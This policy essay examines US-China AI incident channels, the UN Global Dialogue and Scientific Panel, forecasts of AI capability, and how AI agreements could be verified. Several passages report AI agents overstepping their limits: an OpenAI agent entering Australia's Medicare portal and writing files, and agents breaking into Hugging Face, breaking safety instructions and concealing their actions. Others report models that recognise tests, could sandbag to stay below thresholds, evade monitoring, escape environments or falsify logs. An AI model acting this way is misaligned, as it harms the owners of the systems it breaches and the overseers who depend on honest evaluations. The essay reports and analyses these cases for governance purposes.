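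An American company's agent, looking for data, could enter the computers of a Chinese electricity network and cause a blackout. Chinese engineers would see an intrusion from American servers. If an American official called an hour later to explain that it was an accident, a Chinese general would have to consider whether the caller was telling the truth, mistaken, or covering for a deliberate attack. Even in the United States, Stella Biderman of the research group EleutherAI said of the Hugging Face attack, "If this was a Chinese model, it would be considered an act of cyberwarfare."

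A warning would be more believable if it arrived before China discovered the intrusion. Details that China could check would also help, such as which systems the agent had reached, when it had stopped and how to block it. The two governments could agree in advance that the receiver will confirm the message, search its own networks and ask questions before retaliating. None of this would prove good faith. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) treats the channel as a confidence-building measure without enforcement or verification.

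The details that make a warning credible can also expose weaknesses. If the agent got in through a flaw in widely used software, the receiver of a precise warning would also learn a way into other networks. Triolo thinks the channel will last only if the two sides protect sensitive information.

Several proposals try to build trust through routine. Logogram suggests a voluntary channel, with regular non-emergency exchanges to keep it working. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, likewise want Washington and Beijing to talk regularly. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a standing dialogue informed by the two countries' talks on military safety at sea. They find that such talks survive when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some practical value in them. Small incidents could serve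 this purpose well, since they would give staff something to discuss that is too minor to worry military leaders.

### Who would have heard about the Medicare breach?

An Australian case helps show what is missing. OpenAI said that in June 2026, during internal training and evaluation, one of its models entered non-public parts of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. (Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme.) The models were trying to look up answers and "took actions we did not intend", according to the company's statement in Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

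OpenAI and the Australian government agree that there is no evidence the agent accessed patient records, but they emphasize different details. OpenAI says the access was limited to aggregate health statistics and internal file names. Australian authorities say the agent also wrote files to an internal server, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files*. Investigators are checking whether the agent accessed three other Australian systems.

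EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese dated the Medicare portal access to 18 June. Neither OpenAI nor the Australian government noticed it that day, so nobody could have reported it to any forum then. Nineteen days later, delegates at the Global Dialogue in Geneva discussed incident reporting without knowing about this recent incident.

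OpenAI says it learned of the access in August, during a wider review it began partly because of the Hugging Face attack. No federal rule required it to tell the US government. Some US states have laws on reporting AI incidents, but a report to a state office would not by itself have reached the Australian government. The Global Dialogue had no mechanism for receiving reports, and its next session was nine months away.

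On 10 September OpenAI emailed a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. OpenAI seems to have done so voluntarily. Services Australia told the cyber security centre of the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence service, on 15 September. A minister and then Albanese's office found out over the following days. Emails and texts described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) show delays inside the Australian government too.

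Other governments could read about the case after Albanese spoke to reporters in New York on 23 September. The UN Security Council discussed AI safety that day, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke to the Council. But no rule required anyone to bring the case before the Council, which does not meet in Geneva.

The incident channel did not exist yet, and Australia would not have been on it. If the agent had entered a Chinese health agency instead, OpenAI would still have had no federal duty to inform the US government. If OpenAI had done so anyway, an American official would have had to decide whether an incident involving unpublished health statistics was a national security event, and would probably have concluded that it was not. Chinese investigators who later found files from an American AI system on a government server might have disagreed. The misunderstanding LaRoche worries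 about could begin this way, even with a working hotline.

A duty to report would have removed only part of the delay. Eighty-four days passed between the breach and the email, and OpenAI knew about the breach for between 10 and 40 of them, depending on when in August it found out. A rule requiring immediate notice could have saved that time. Saving the rest would have required OpenAI to monitor its models more closely during training, or Australia to monitor its own systems.

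Governments already have such a rule for nuclear accidents. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, they agreed on a convention that requires a country to notify others of an accident that could affect them. The United States, China and Australia have all joined it. A similar convention for AI would include countries that a direct line between two capitals leaves out, and the Global Dialogue would be a natural place to propose it.

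### Should the Global Dialogue discuss security?

A week before the July session, Konstantinos Komaitis (2026) argued in *The Three Temptations Facing the UN's First Global AI Dialogue in Geneva* that the Dialogue would become "largely irrelevant" if it pretended that security did not belong in AI governance, and that governments would hold the most important conversations elsewhere. He listed military applications, cyber resilience, the security of frontier models, critical infrastructure and supply chains as central to how governments think about AI.

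He does not think rivalry is a reason to delay talks. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first met in Geneva in 1985, during a dangerous phase of the Cold War. They resolved few immediate disputes but showed that rivals could talk before they trusted each other.

The objection to including security is that it would drive states away. Governments adopted the Dialogue's mandate without a vote only after negotiators had restricted it to non-military AI. A military power that feared questions about its armed forces could send a junior official or nobody, and could also oppose the Dialogue's renewal when the General Assembly reviews the mandate. Many developing countries came to discuss computing power and skills, and a dispute among great powers would use up the two days a year they have to do so. At the New York meeting in February, participants warned strongly against letting the mandate drift.

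Komaitis accepts part of this. He warns that if security became the only topic, cooperation would narrow, governments would share less, and the talks would turn into bargaining between blocs. He proposes discussing security alongside interoperability, human rights and development.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because "security" covers several different things. The mandate excludes only the military domain, so delegates may already discuss how to protect a hospital from an AI-enabled attack, how developers keep their models from being stolen, or what to do about an AI agent in a government database. Komaitis is right about these subjects, and small countries have as much reason as large ones to raise them.

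The reply is more convincing for military use. António Guterres called for a ban on autonomous weapons at the July session without visibly harming the Dialogue, but governments only had to listen to his speech. If armies were asked how they use AI to plan operations, few would answer in front of 192 other states. Asking would probably lose the Dialogue some of its members' goodwill and produce very little information.

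### The agenda items and the formats

In the table, "possible" means that a format's mandate or published plans are broad enough to include a subject but do not name it. The last column covers talks held outside Geneva, for comparison.

| Item | Global Dialogue | 2024 Geneva talks | Weapons talks | Geneva AI Summit | US-China AI dialogue of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Possible | No public record | No | Possible | Not announced |
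| Testing before release | Possible; many speakers asked for it | No public record | No | Possible | On the expected US agenda |
| Models used inside companies | Possible | No public record | No | Possible | Not announced |
| Loss of control | Possible | US officials reportedly raised it | Only for weapons | Possible | Bessent named it |
| Cyber and biological misuse | Possible, except military uses | US officials raised misuse in general | No | Possible | Bessent named it |
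| Open-weight models | Named, but not as a risk | No public record | No | Possible | Not announced |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Possible; some leaders raised it | No public record | No | Possible | Not announced |
| Military use | Excluded | Nuclear risk, reportedly | Only lethal autonomous weapons | Not in published plans | Unwritten understanding between the presidents |
| Incident alerts | Possible; many speakers asked for them | No public record | No | Possible | Channel agreed, details unsettled |

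## Why governments do not agree on where capabilities are heading

The governments that meet in Geneva disagree about what the best AI systems can do now and how fast that will change. A government that expects little change before 2030 has no reason to put political effort into thresholds or hotlines, while one that expects AI to outperform its best scientists by 2028 may want to discuss little else. Better evidence could narrow both disagreements. But answering these questions honestly would also harm some governments' interests more than others', and evidence does much less to change that.

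### What the best systems can do now

Researchers usually measure capability with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark is useful only while the best systems still fail part of it. The United Nations Scientific Panel's July 2026 report shows how quickly a benchmark can stop being useful. On GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, the best score rose from 36% in 2023 to about 95%. On FrontierMath, which tests mathematical reasoning, it rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88%. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions written specifically to be hard for general-purpose models, yet the top score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. A minister who followed only GPQA would see progress appear to level off in 2026 because the best systems already answered nearly every question correctly.

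A score can also be too high if the model saw the answers during training, or too low if the model hides an ability or the testers give it too little to work with. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, describes tests by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) that limited each model to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. AISI has allowed up to 100 million in other experiments, and it thinks the newest models would gain most from a larger allowance. A criminal group with a big budget might therefore get better results from a model than the standard test did.

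This gives a delegate who dislikes a result a respectable reason to doubt it, whichever way it points.

Most delegates cannot check for themselves where capabilities are heading. AISI has studied more than 30 frontier systems, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, but few other governments have anything comparable. Even a government with good testers may not see the latest model. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimated in November 2026 that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that this estimate is for a model newer than the one Anthropic had just released. He considers the two models fairly close in ability, so the public was not far behind in this case, but outsiders know that only because Anthropic gave METR access.

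Models also increasingly suspect that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, reports that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The institute had predicted in May that AI systems would become harder to oversee. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

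Anthropic gives a lower figure for the same model, 43% of its audit transcripts, because it counts only those where a review of the model's internal state linked the suspicion to a concrete choice. The comparable figure for the earlier Opus 5.5 was 36%. cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that Anthropic does not say how the suspicion changed the model's choices, or by how much. A government would need to know this. The 96% hardly matters if the model behaves the same way whether or not it suspects a test, but if it behaves better when it suspects one, a clean result is weak evidence about how it will act in use.

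People can disagree even about an event that investigators have studied in detail. On 21 September the Scientific Panel published its first thematic brief, on the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. The UN press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), says the immediate lesson is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. Its graver concern is that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. A government that considers only the immediate lesson will ask for better cybersecurity, while one that shares the graver concern will also ask whether companies should keep training agents this way.

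Differing definitions of loss of control add to the confusion. The UN brief defines it as the point at which people can no longer reliably steer, limit or halt an AI system that acts on its own. The Hugging Face agents arguably met that definition until people stopped them. They did not meet the stricter definition in the International AI Safety Report, which also requires that nobody has a clear path to regaining control. So one delegation could say that loss of control happened in July 2026 and another that it has never happened, without either getting a fact wrong.

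### The Scientific Panel and the doubling of task lengths

The General Assembly created the Panel partly to give governments a common answer to such questions. The International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's digital technology office reviewed more than 2,600 applicants, and António Guterres chose 40 of them, according to the UN's *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*. He then sent the list to the Assembly.

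The Assembly created the Panel without a vote in August 2025, but the list of its members went to a vote in February 2026 and passed 117 to 2, according to the UN's meeting record. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, regretted that anyone had called a vote. Two Americans, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, serve on the Panel, but the vote suggests that their government may dismiss findings they helped to write.

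The Panel's best-known finding is that the length of certain software tasks that AI can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. The measurements come from METR, whose researchers time skilled people on a set of software tasks, give the same tasks to AI agents, and work out the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, called its time horizon. A model with a ten-hour time horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a human expert ten hours, though the model itself may need only minutes.

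Most of the spread in the range of four to seven months appears to come from the trend getting faster, rather than from a margin of error around one steady rate. A chart in the Panel's report shows a doubling time of 6.6 months before October 2024 and 4.6 months since.

A task of length L grows to L × 2^(t/d) after t months, where d is the doubling time. The table starts from ten hours as an example. Ten months is the gap between the Global Dialogue's sessions in July 2026 and May 2027, and 24 months is how long Camelli and de Mooij would give governments to negotiate their roadmap.

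| Doubling time | After 10 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months (fast end of the range) | 57 hours | 640 hours |
| 4.6 months (since October 2024) | 45 hours | 372 hours |
| 6.6 months (before October 2024) | 29 hours | 124 hours |
| 7 months (slow end of the range) | 27 hours | 108 hours |

In working time, the ten-hour task grows to three or four days by the next session at the slow rate, and to about a week and a half at the fast one. After two years, it reaches under three weeks (108 hours) at the slow rate and sixteen weeks at the fast one. The fast rate reaches 108 hours after about 14 months, only ten months sooner than the slow rate, so the disagreement over which rate is right is mainly about how much time governments have left.

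Either rate could slow down or speed up. The Panel notes that shortages of energy and high-quality data hamper steady progress. But AI developers reportedly use AI to write 75% of their new code, and some forecasters expect this to speed up development of the next models. Succeeding half the time is also too unreliable for many jobs, and METR's tasks have clear goals and answers that can be checked quickly, unlike much human work. A doubling of task length therefore does not mean that economic value or danger doubles, though even an unreliable tool can be enough for an attacker who can try a hundred times.

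The Panel describes what may come next but gives no dates. It expects early agents that handle real tasks in the short term, networks of agents and models that can reason about causes in the medium term, and agents that improve themselves in the long term. This was probably the only wording that 40 people could accept, but it isn't much use to a minister deciding whether to hire ten evaluators this year or next.

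### Waiting for clear evidence

The Panel also describes an "evidence dilemma". Good decisions about AI depend on evidence, but a government that waits for clear proof may miss its chance to prevent the harm (UN, 2026). For example, researchers might take a year to show that models can help with a dangerous task. At the fast rate, the length of the tasks that AI can complete will have grown eightfold in that time, so the finding will apply to models no longer used at the frontier.

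Taken too far, the argument could justify acting on any fear, since a lack of evidence would never count against it. A finance minister could fairly ask what result would make its supporters less worried. The argument is most convincing for harms that nobody can reverse, such as the release of an engineered virus or a dangerous open-weight model. With a faulty loan-scoring tool, a government can usually watch what happens and then correct the mistake.

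### Other forecasts and how well they did

The International AI Safety Report is the other main official assessment. Governments at the 2023 Bletchley summit asked for the series, as Bengio and colleagues explain. The February 2026 edition cited a doubling time of seven months, according to the Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report*, and projected that AI could complete tasks lasting several hours by 2027. That projection was reasonable given its data, but it was out of date by December 2026, when models were often finishing software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more.

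The two reports' agreement on exponential growth is weaker evidence than it seems, because both rely on METR's measurements and Bengio helped to lead both. A better check comes from AISI, a government body that runs its own tests and has no product to sell. It also underestimated the pace of progress. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every eight months. By May 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months, and the two newest models were ahead of even that trend, Shah reports.

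Early in 2026 the OECD set out four scenarios for AI in 2030, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, and it treated all four as plausible. In the slowest, AI resembles the systems of the mid-2020s, and in the fastest, it matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. This presented the uncertainty honestly, but it let each government pick the scenario that suited its existing policy. The events of 2026 have made the stalled scenario hard to defend.

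In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) were the least accurate. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had expected faster progress than most, yet he predicted a best score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and models reached 94% by September.

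Diplomats tend to discount what company leaders say about AI because those leaders have shares to sell. Over these 18 months, a government would have forecast well by discounting their claims slightly, and badly by ignoring them in favour of neutral forecasters. But 18 months is a short record, and Todd scored things that are easy to count, such as revenue and test results, so the record doesn't show that company leaders are good judges of how dangerous their systems are.

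On 10 November the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, moved its forecasts sharply earlier in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All the contributors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development. Before the update, even the contributor with the earliest forecast gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The contributors put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company.

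The group moved its dates back after publishing *AI 2027* and has now brought them forward again. Forecasts that change this much are a shaky basis for a treaty, but a government that delays action until they settle may still be waiting when the predicted event happens.

In a large survey cited by the Panel, economists disagreed much less about how fast AI would improve than about how that improvement would affect the economy. The median economist expected AI to help raise US productivity growth to about 1.2% a year by 2030, and to only about 2% if AI advanced rapidly. A finance ministry that reads these figures may conclude that AI is an ordinary technology, while an intelligence agency in the same government may read about Hugging Face and conclude the opposite, and both could send representatives to Geneva.

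### What it costs a government to say so

No government has published a full account of where it thinks AI is heading, so outsiders have to infer each government's view from its speeches, votes and laws, which are not always consistent.

**The United States.** The Trump administration talks as if extraordinary AI systems were close. It calls its dialogue with China the Super Intelligence Dialogue, and in October 2026 President Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. In June 2026 his Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide for 18 days, which is hard to explain unless officials believed the models were dangerous. Yet on 14 September, according to the Associated Press, Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax".

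These positions are consistent if the administration thinks that AI will be very powerful and that the United States can handle it. They also suit its interests. Officials would undercut their own case for controlling chip exports if they said powerful AI was far away, and they would strengthen the case for the international regulation they oppose if they said it was close and nobody knew how to control it.

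**China.** In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. By contrast, the Chinese response at the 2024 Geneva talks was dismissive.

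Many people in China nevertheless suspect that American safety warnings are meant to justify export controls. They have some grounds for this, since Anthropic, which warns about AI's dangers more than most companies do, has also publicly supported restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. Cui Fan expressed a careful version of the same suspicion in November, complaining that Washington wants both joint risk management and a lasting lead.

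The suspicion is about American motives, though, and a warning can be correct even if it serves the interests of whoever gives it. The *Qiushi* essay suggests that at least part of the Party now accepts that the danger is real, regardless of American motives. Agreeing with Americans about it is harder, because a Chinese official who says that the most capable models threaten humanity partly concedes that China should not have the chips to build them.

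The same warning is easier to accept from the UN. When the Panel published its report, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, relayed Bengio's warning about catastrophic harm without a rebuttal. Within a week, a centre at Fudan University published its own reading, *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026), which discussed how to implement the Panel's work.

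**The European Union.** European leaders have made some of the boldest official statements. In May 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, told a budget conference that officials had once expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050 and now expected it in 2026. Scientists asked her to withdraw the claim, partly because the Commission's cited evidence included remarks by the heads of AI companies. The forecast now looks more plausible than its critics expected, but their complaint about the evidence was fair. In July 2026 Roberto Viola expressed a similar view at the Global Dialogue.

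That same month, an amendment to the EU's AI Act took effect, postponing the duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The delay does not cover the Act's rules for general-purpose models, so it does not directly contradict European leaders' statements about fast progress, but it does show the difficulty they face. If progress is as fast as they say, Europe needs strict rules soon, but those rules might keep away the American and Chinese companies it needs to catch up with.

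**Developing countries.** The Group of 77 has no common forecast. In February it regretted the vote on the Panel and called for frameworks that guarantee developing countries a fair say in AI governance. Its July statement was about access. At the UN in September, leaders from the Global South spoke mostly about AI's benefits. Their governments have good reason to be careful with forecasts of dangerous AI, since these could be used to justify denying them advanced models or chips.

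They also have a reason to take fast forecasts seriously, though their speeches mention it less often. The Panel found that poorer countries are disproportionately exposed to AI misuse because they have fewer resources to resist or recover from it. It also found that models are more likely to give unsafe answers in languages with little training data than in English. If dangerous capabilities spread quickly, countries with no cyber response team will be more vulnerable than those with several.

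### Can the Panel settle the argument?

A scientific body could help, because a government may find it easier to accept a finding than to make the same claim itself. That works only if governments trust the body. Guterres called the Panel "fully independent" when he presented its co-chairs on 1 July, according to the UN's *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026). A week later, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden disputed this in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026). They said they had seen no evidence that anyone had captured the Panel, but that outsiders could not tell whether anyone had.

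The Panel's report names its donors: Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, whose wealth comes from the technology sector. It does not give the amounts or conditions of their donations, or include declarations of the members' interests. The European Medicines Agency, by contrast, publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database.

They were also concerned that governments might be able to filter the AI Panel's work, as on the UN's climate panel, where governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. The AI Panel states that it had full discretion over what went into its report, but it is unclear whether this will hold for later reports.

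Their criticism of the evidence applies most directly to forecasts. The Panel warns that developers run many of the safety tests on their own systems, but it relies heavily on evidence from developers and people close to them, including the estimated doubling time. The criticism is only partly fair to METR, which sets its own tasks but needs companies' permission to test unreleased models. AISI, which is part of the British government, found a similar doubling time for cyber tasks. So the finding of rapid growth would probably hold even if the Panel were less independent than Guterres says.

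Tucker and colleagues also object that the Panel plays down disagreement among its members. It reports a broad consensus and notes that no member has to endorse every point, but readers cannot see who disagreed about what. This seems to me the most useful criticism for diplomats.

If 25 members expected self-improving AI within five years and 15 did not, governments would learn far more from that split and each side's reasons than from a statement all 40 could accept.

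Governments are partly to blame. In CFR's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, a former negotiator for developing countries, recalls that governments could not agree on detailed principles for the Panel and settled for a vague resolution. Unlike the UN's science panels on climate and biodiversity, the AI Panel has no plenary of member states to set rules on conflicts of interest. Oweke adds that governments did not want the UN's digital technology office to run the secretariat alone. Guterres drew its staff from three UN bodies but put his technology envoy, Amandeep Gill, in charge of coordinating them, according to a UN transcript.

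The criticism grew sharper in September, when *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. A conflict of interest gives a government that dislikes a finding an easy way to reject it, even without evidence that anyone changed the finding.

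The UN has mainly replied that Panel members serve in a personal capacity, independent of any government, company or institution. This describes the members' legal position, but readers learn little from it about their funding. Gill went further and called the realities in the report "independently verified". That is too strong, because the Panel reviews other people's research and has no power to test a model. Tucker and colleagues propose that the Panel publish its methods and its members' interests, show where members disagree, and set up a committee that could exclude a member from a topic. They also propose pooling donations so that no single government pays for a particular piece of work. These changes would make an inconvenient forecast harder to dismiss without slowing the Panel down much.

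### What governments can agree on without a shared forecast

Two governments can disagree about when AI will reach a dangerous capability and still agree on what to do if it does. For example, they could require developers to keep the weights of any model that passes a certain biological weapons test under military-grade security. A government that expects such a model in 2027 would get the rule in time, while one that doesn't expect it before 2040 could agree because it doesn't expect to have to apply the rule for years.

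The agreement still requires some forecasting, because governments need time to respond once a model reaches the threshold. Suppose they consider a time horizon of 160 hours dangerous and need a year to prepare. If the horizon doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year, so they have to start preparing when it reaches 20 hours. If it doubles every seven months, it grows about 3.3-fold, and they can wait until it reaches 49 hours. Governments that cannot agree on the rate could start at 20 hours. If the doubling time turned out to be seven months, they would have started about nine months too early, which is a fairly minor mistake.

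The threshold also has to be a number that is agreed in advance and that somebody other than the developer can check. Otherwise a company can always decide that the latest increase was not quite enough. In November Anthropic judged, under its own policy, that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Mowshowitz thought the company could not defend this judgement with confidence, given METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold acceleration. He agreed that the model had not crossed Anthropic's higher threshold for biological weapons, but complained that nobody had said what result would have crossed it. In one exercise, graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5.

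Any capability threshold is less reliable if models can recognise tests, because a model could underperform to stay below it. Governments could therefore add triggers based on events outside tests. An agent that escapes its environment, falsifies its logs or enters another country's computers has shown that it can do so, whatever its test scores. The Hugging Face attack would have triggered such a rule had one existed in July 2026, without anyone having to predict what AI will be capable of in 2030.

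Some measures make sense under any forecast of AI progress. According to the Panel, Firefox's developers used advanced models to help fix 423 security bugs in April 2026, up from 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Those repairs would protect people from ordinary criminals even if AI progress stopped tomorrow. Governments that have put off similar work on their hospitals and power stations will have very little time to catch up if progress continues at the current rate.

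## What rival governments could share and check

If two governments agreed on a capability threshold, each would still need to know whether the other had crossed it. They would also have to tell each other enough to make the rule work without giving away the technology they are competing over. The United States did something similar in the early 1960s, when it shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of a lock that prevents unauthorised nuclear detonations. Both countries were safer if neither set off a weapon by mistake, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

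Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, cite this case as an example of why rivals cooperate. They also set out four risks of working with a rival on AI safety. The work could make AI in general more capable, help the rival more than oneself, expose secrets about something else (such as weak points in a power grid), or give a hostile partner a chance to do damage, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software. They assessed four research areas against these risks and judged verification methods and shared protocols safer than shared infrastructure and joint evaluations. These are expert judgements, not measurements of actual leaks. They also leave out the benefits, so a government can use them to compare risks but not to decide which cooperation is most worthwhile.

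The United States and China seem to have enough in common to start talking. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, read 44 American and Chinese policy and company documents in their original languages, labelled each passage by the risk or policy it discussed, and graded the overlap as strong, moderate or weak. They found at least moderate overlap on every major risk they tracked except privacy. They left out international declarations, sensibly, since governments are often more agreeable abroad than at home. But they collected the documents in April 2024 and relied heavily on a Biden executive order that has since been rescinded. Governments that share a goal such as reliable AI may also still refuse to let a rival check their systems, which is much harder to agree on.

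*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* makes a more direct case for sharing. It compares AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but share safety information, and suggests cooperation on risk evaluations, risk-management standards and some verification methods. The comparison works better for companies than for governments, which may fear that a rival would use shared information in a war.

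### From shared definitions to access to models

Governments reveal almost nothing by agreeing on a definition of an AI incident, because it records what both sides already know. The main danger is that one government slants it in its own favour, as states and companies have sometimes done with technical standards. Officials can test a definition on past cases before they rely on it. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) does this with ten incidents, changing details such as the number of countries affected to see when the result changes. Its criteria exclude the Israeli military's reported use of AI to identify targets. They call for escalation over a network of more than 280 websites, linked to Russian military intelligence, that seeded AI training data with propaganda.

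An incident notice reveals more, because it can show how a government learned of the incident. Investigators identified the Russian network through intelligence work, journalism and audits of chatbots, not through AI companies' own records. If American spies learned of an accident at a Chinese laboratory, Washington could hardly send a warning through the new incident channel without exposing them. A government that reports an incident with its own model avoids that problem, but its rival learns something about what the model can do.

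Test methods, which Bessent wants the US-China AI dialogue of 2026 to cover, are even more sensitive. The software that runs a test is fairly harmless, and public bodies in Britain and Singapore already share theirs. But testers also use special techniques to get the best performance out of a model, and a rival could use them to improve its own models. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" raised scores on many tests, and some developers now build the instruction into their products. A test of whether a model can help with biological weapons may also contain dangerous knowledge, and anyone trying to build such a model could use the test score as a target.

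*The Closing Window* (2026) proposes that the United States and China update each other on their internal AI capabilities, because each needs to know when the other is approaching something catastrophic. Sharing test results would reveal how strong a country's best models are, which could backfire. If Washington learned that an unreleased Chinese model had overtaken the best American one at hacking, some officials would want a mutual limit, but others would want to speed up. The two governments could reveal less by reporting only whether a model had passed an agreed threshold, not its score.

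Giving a rival access to a model reveals more than other forms of sharing. A tester who can only ask questions may still collect enough answers to help train an imitation, and one who obtains the weights has the whole model. The exchange would also be unequal, because American testers can already download China's open-weight models, but Chinese testers cannot download the closed models of the leading American companies.

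Technology can reduce some of these leaks. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration by Britain's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. The participants inspected a piece of code together, then ran it on data that each kept private. Methods like this let a tester see the result but not the model, and the developer never sees the questions, so it cannot train the model to pass. They rely on confidential computing, a feature of recent AI chips that keeps data sealed while the chip works on it. Harack thinks this protection is probably good enough for commercial models, but would not count on it to protect state secrets if the United States or China tried hard to break in.

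### How to check a promise

A binding limit needs more than voluntary exchanges. For *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues reviewed the research and interviewed 18 experts to work out how governments could verify rules on AI projects that use thousands of chips for months. Inspectors would have to confirm that the declared uses of those chips follow the rules and that there are no undeclared uses. Anyone trying to cheat will exploit the weakest check, so strict monitoring of known data centres achieves little if others are easy to hide.

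Each country would start by declaring its large data centres and who owns them. The list would not reveal any model's weights or code. An enemy could use it to choose targets in a war, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were despite a similar risk.

Inspectors would then count the chips and compare the total with what factories had produced. If factories had shipped five million chips and owners declared 4.6 million, the inspectors would have 400,000 to find. The count is feasible because so few companies can make advanced AI chips. TSMC makes almost all of the processors, three companies make the special memory they need, and only ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier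 AI chips to their owners. Many of the rest can probably be traced too, but about a million could remain unaccounted for. Epoch AI has matched only 15% of the chips to the facilities that house them, though it looked only for large facilities.

The third step, finding out what the chips did, is the hardest. Inspectors could start by using power meters and other sensors to estimate how much computing a site did. If a site had done 10²⁶ operations in a month and its declared projects added up to only half of that, its owner would have to explain the rest. The estimate needs to be accurate, because with an error of 5%, the owner of 100,000 chips could hide the work of 5,000.

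To check the declared projects themselves, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, propose a method that keeps the work private:

1. The developer's equipment records digital fingerprints of its data, code and model as training proceeds. A fingerprint does not reveal the original, but it no longer matches if anyone alters the original later.
2. The developer takes the original files to a neutral data centre, which both governments have built and guard together.
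3. Computers there confirm that the files match the fingerprints, run the agreed tests and report only the results.

Baker and colleagues would also rerun parts of the declared training, to see whether it really produces the model that the developer declared.

Inspectors would have to visit the sites to count chips and look for tampering, much as they do at factories under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a visitor could also learn about a site's hardware and its weaknesses. They point to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries flew over each other's territory using only certified sensors with an agreed resolution. AI inspectors could likewise be limited to instruments that both sides had examined beforehand.

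Finally, the people who work on a secret project can report it. Baker and colleagues think governments could introduce whistle-blower programmes and staff interviews sooner than any other check, because they need no new technology. How well they would work depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal those people are. A Chinese or American engineer who spoke to the other country's inspectors might be charged with spying, so an agreement would have to make such reports legal in both countries.

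### Finding a hidden training run

Suppose a government secretly trains a model that needs 10²⁶ operations, close to the figure that South Korea's AI law uses. Each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the speed of Nvidia's H100, and the training makes use of 40% of that speed. On 100,000 chips, the run takes

10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 2.5 million seconds,

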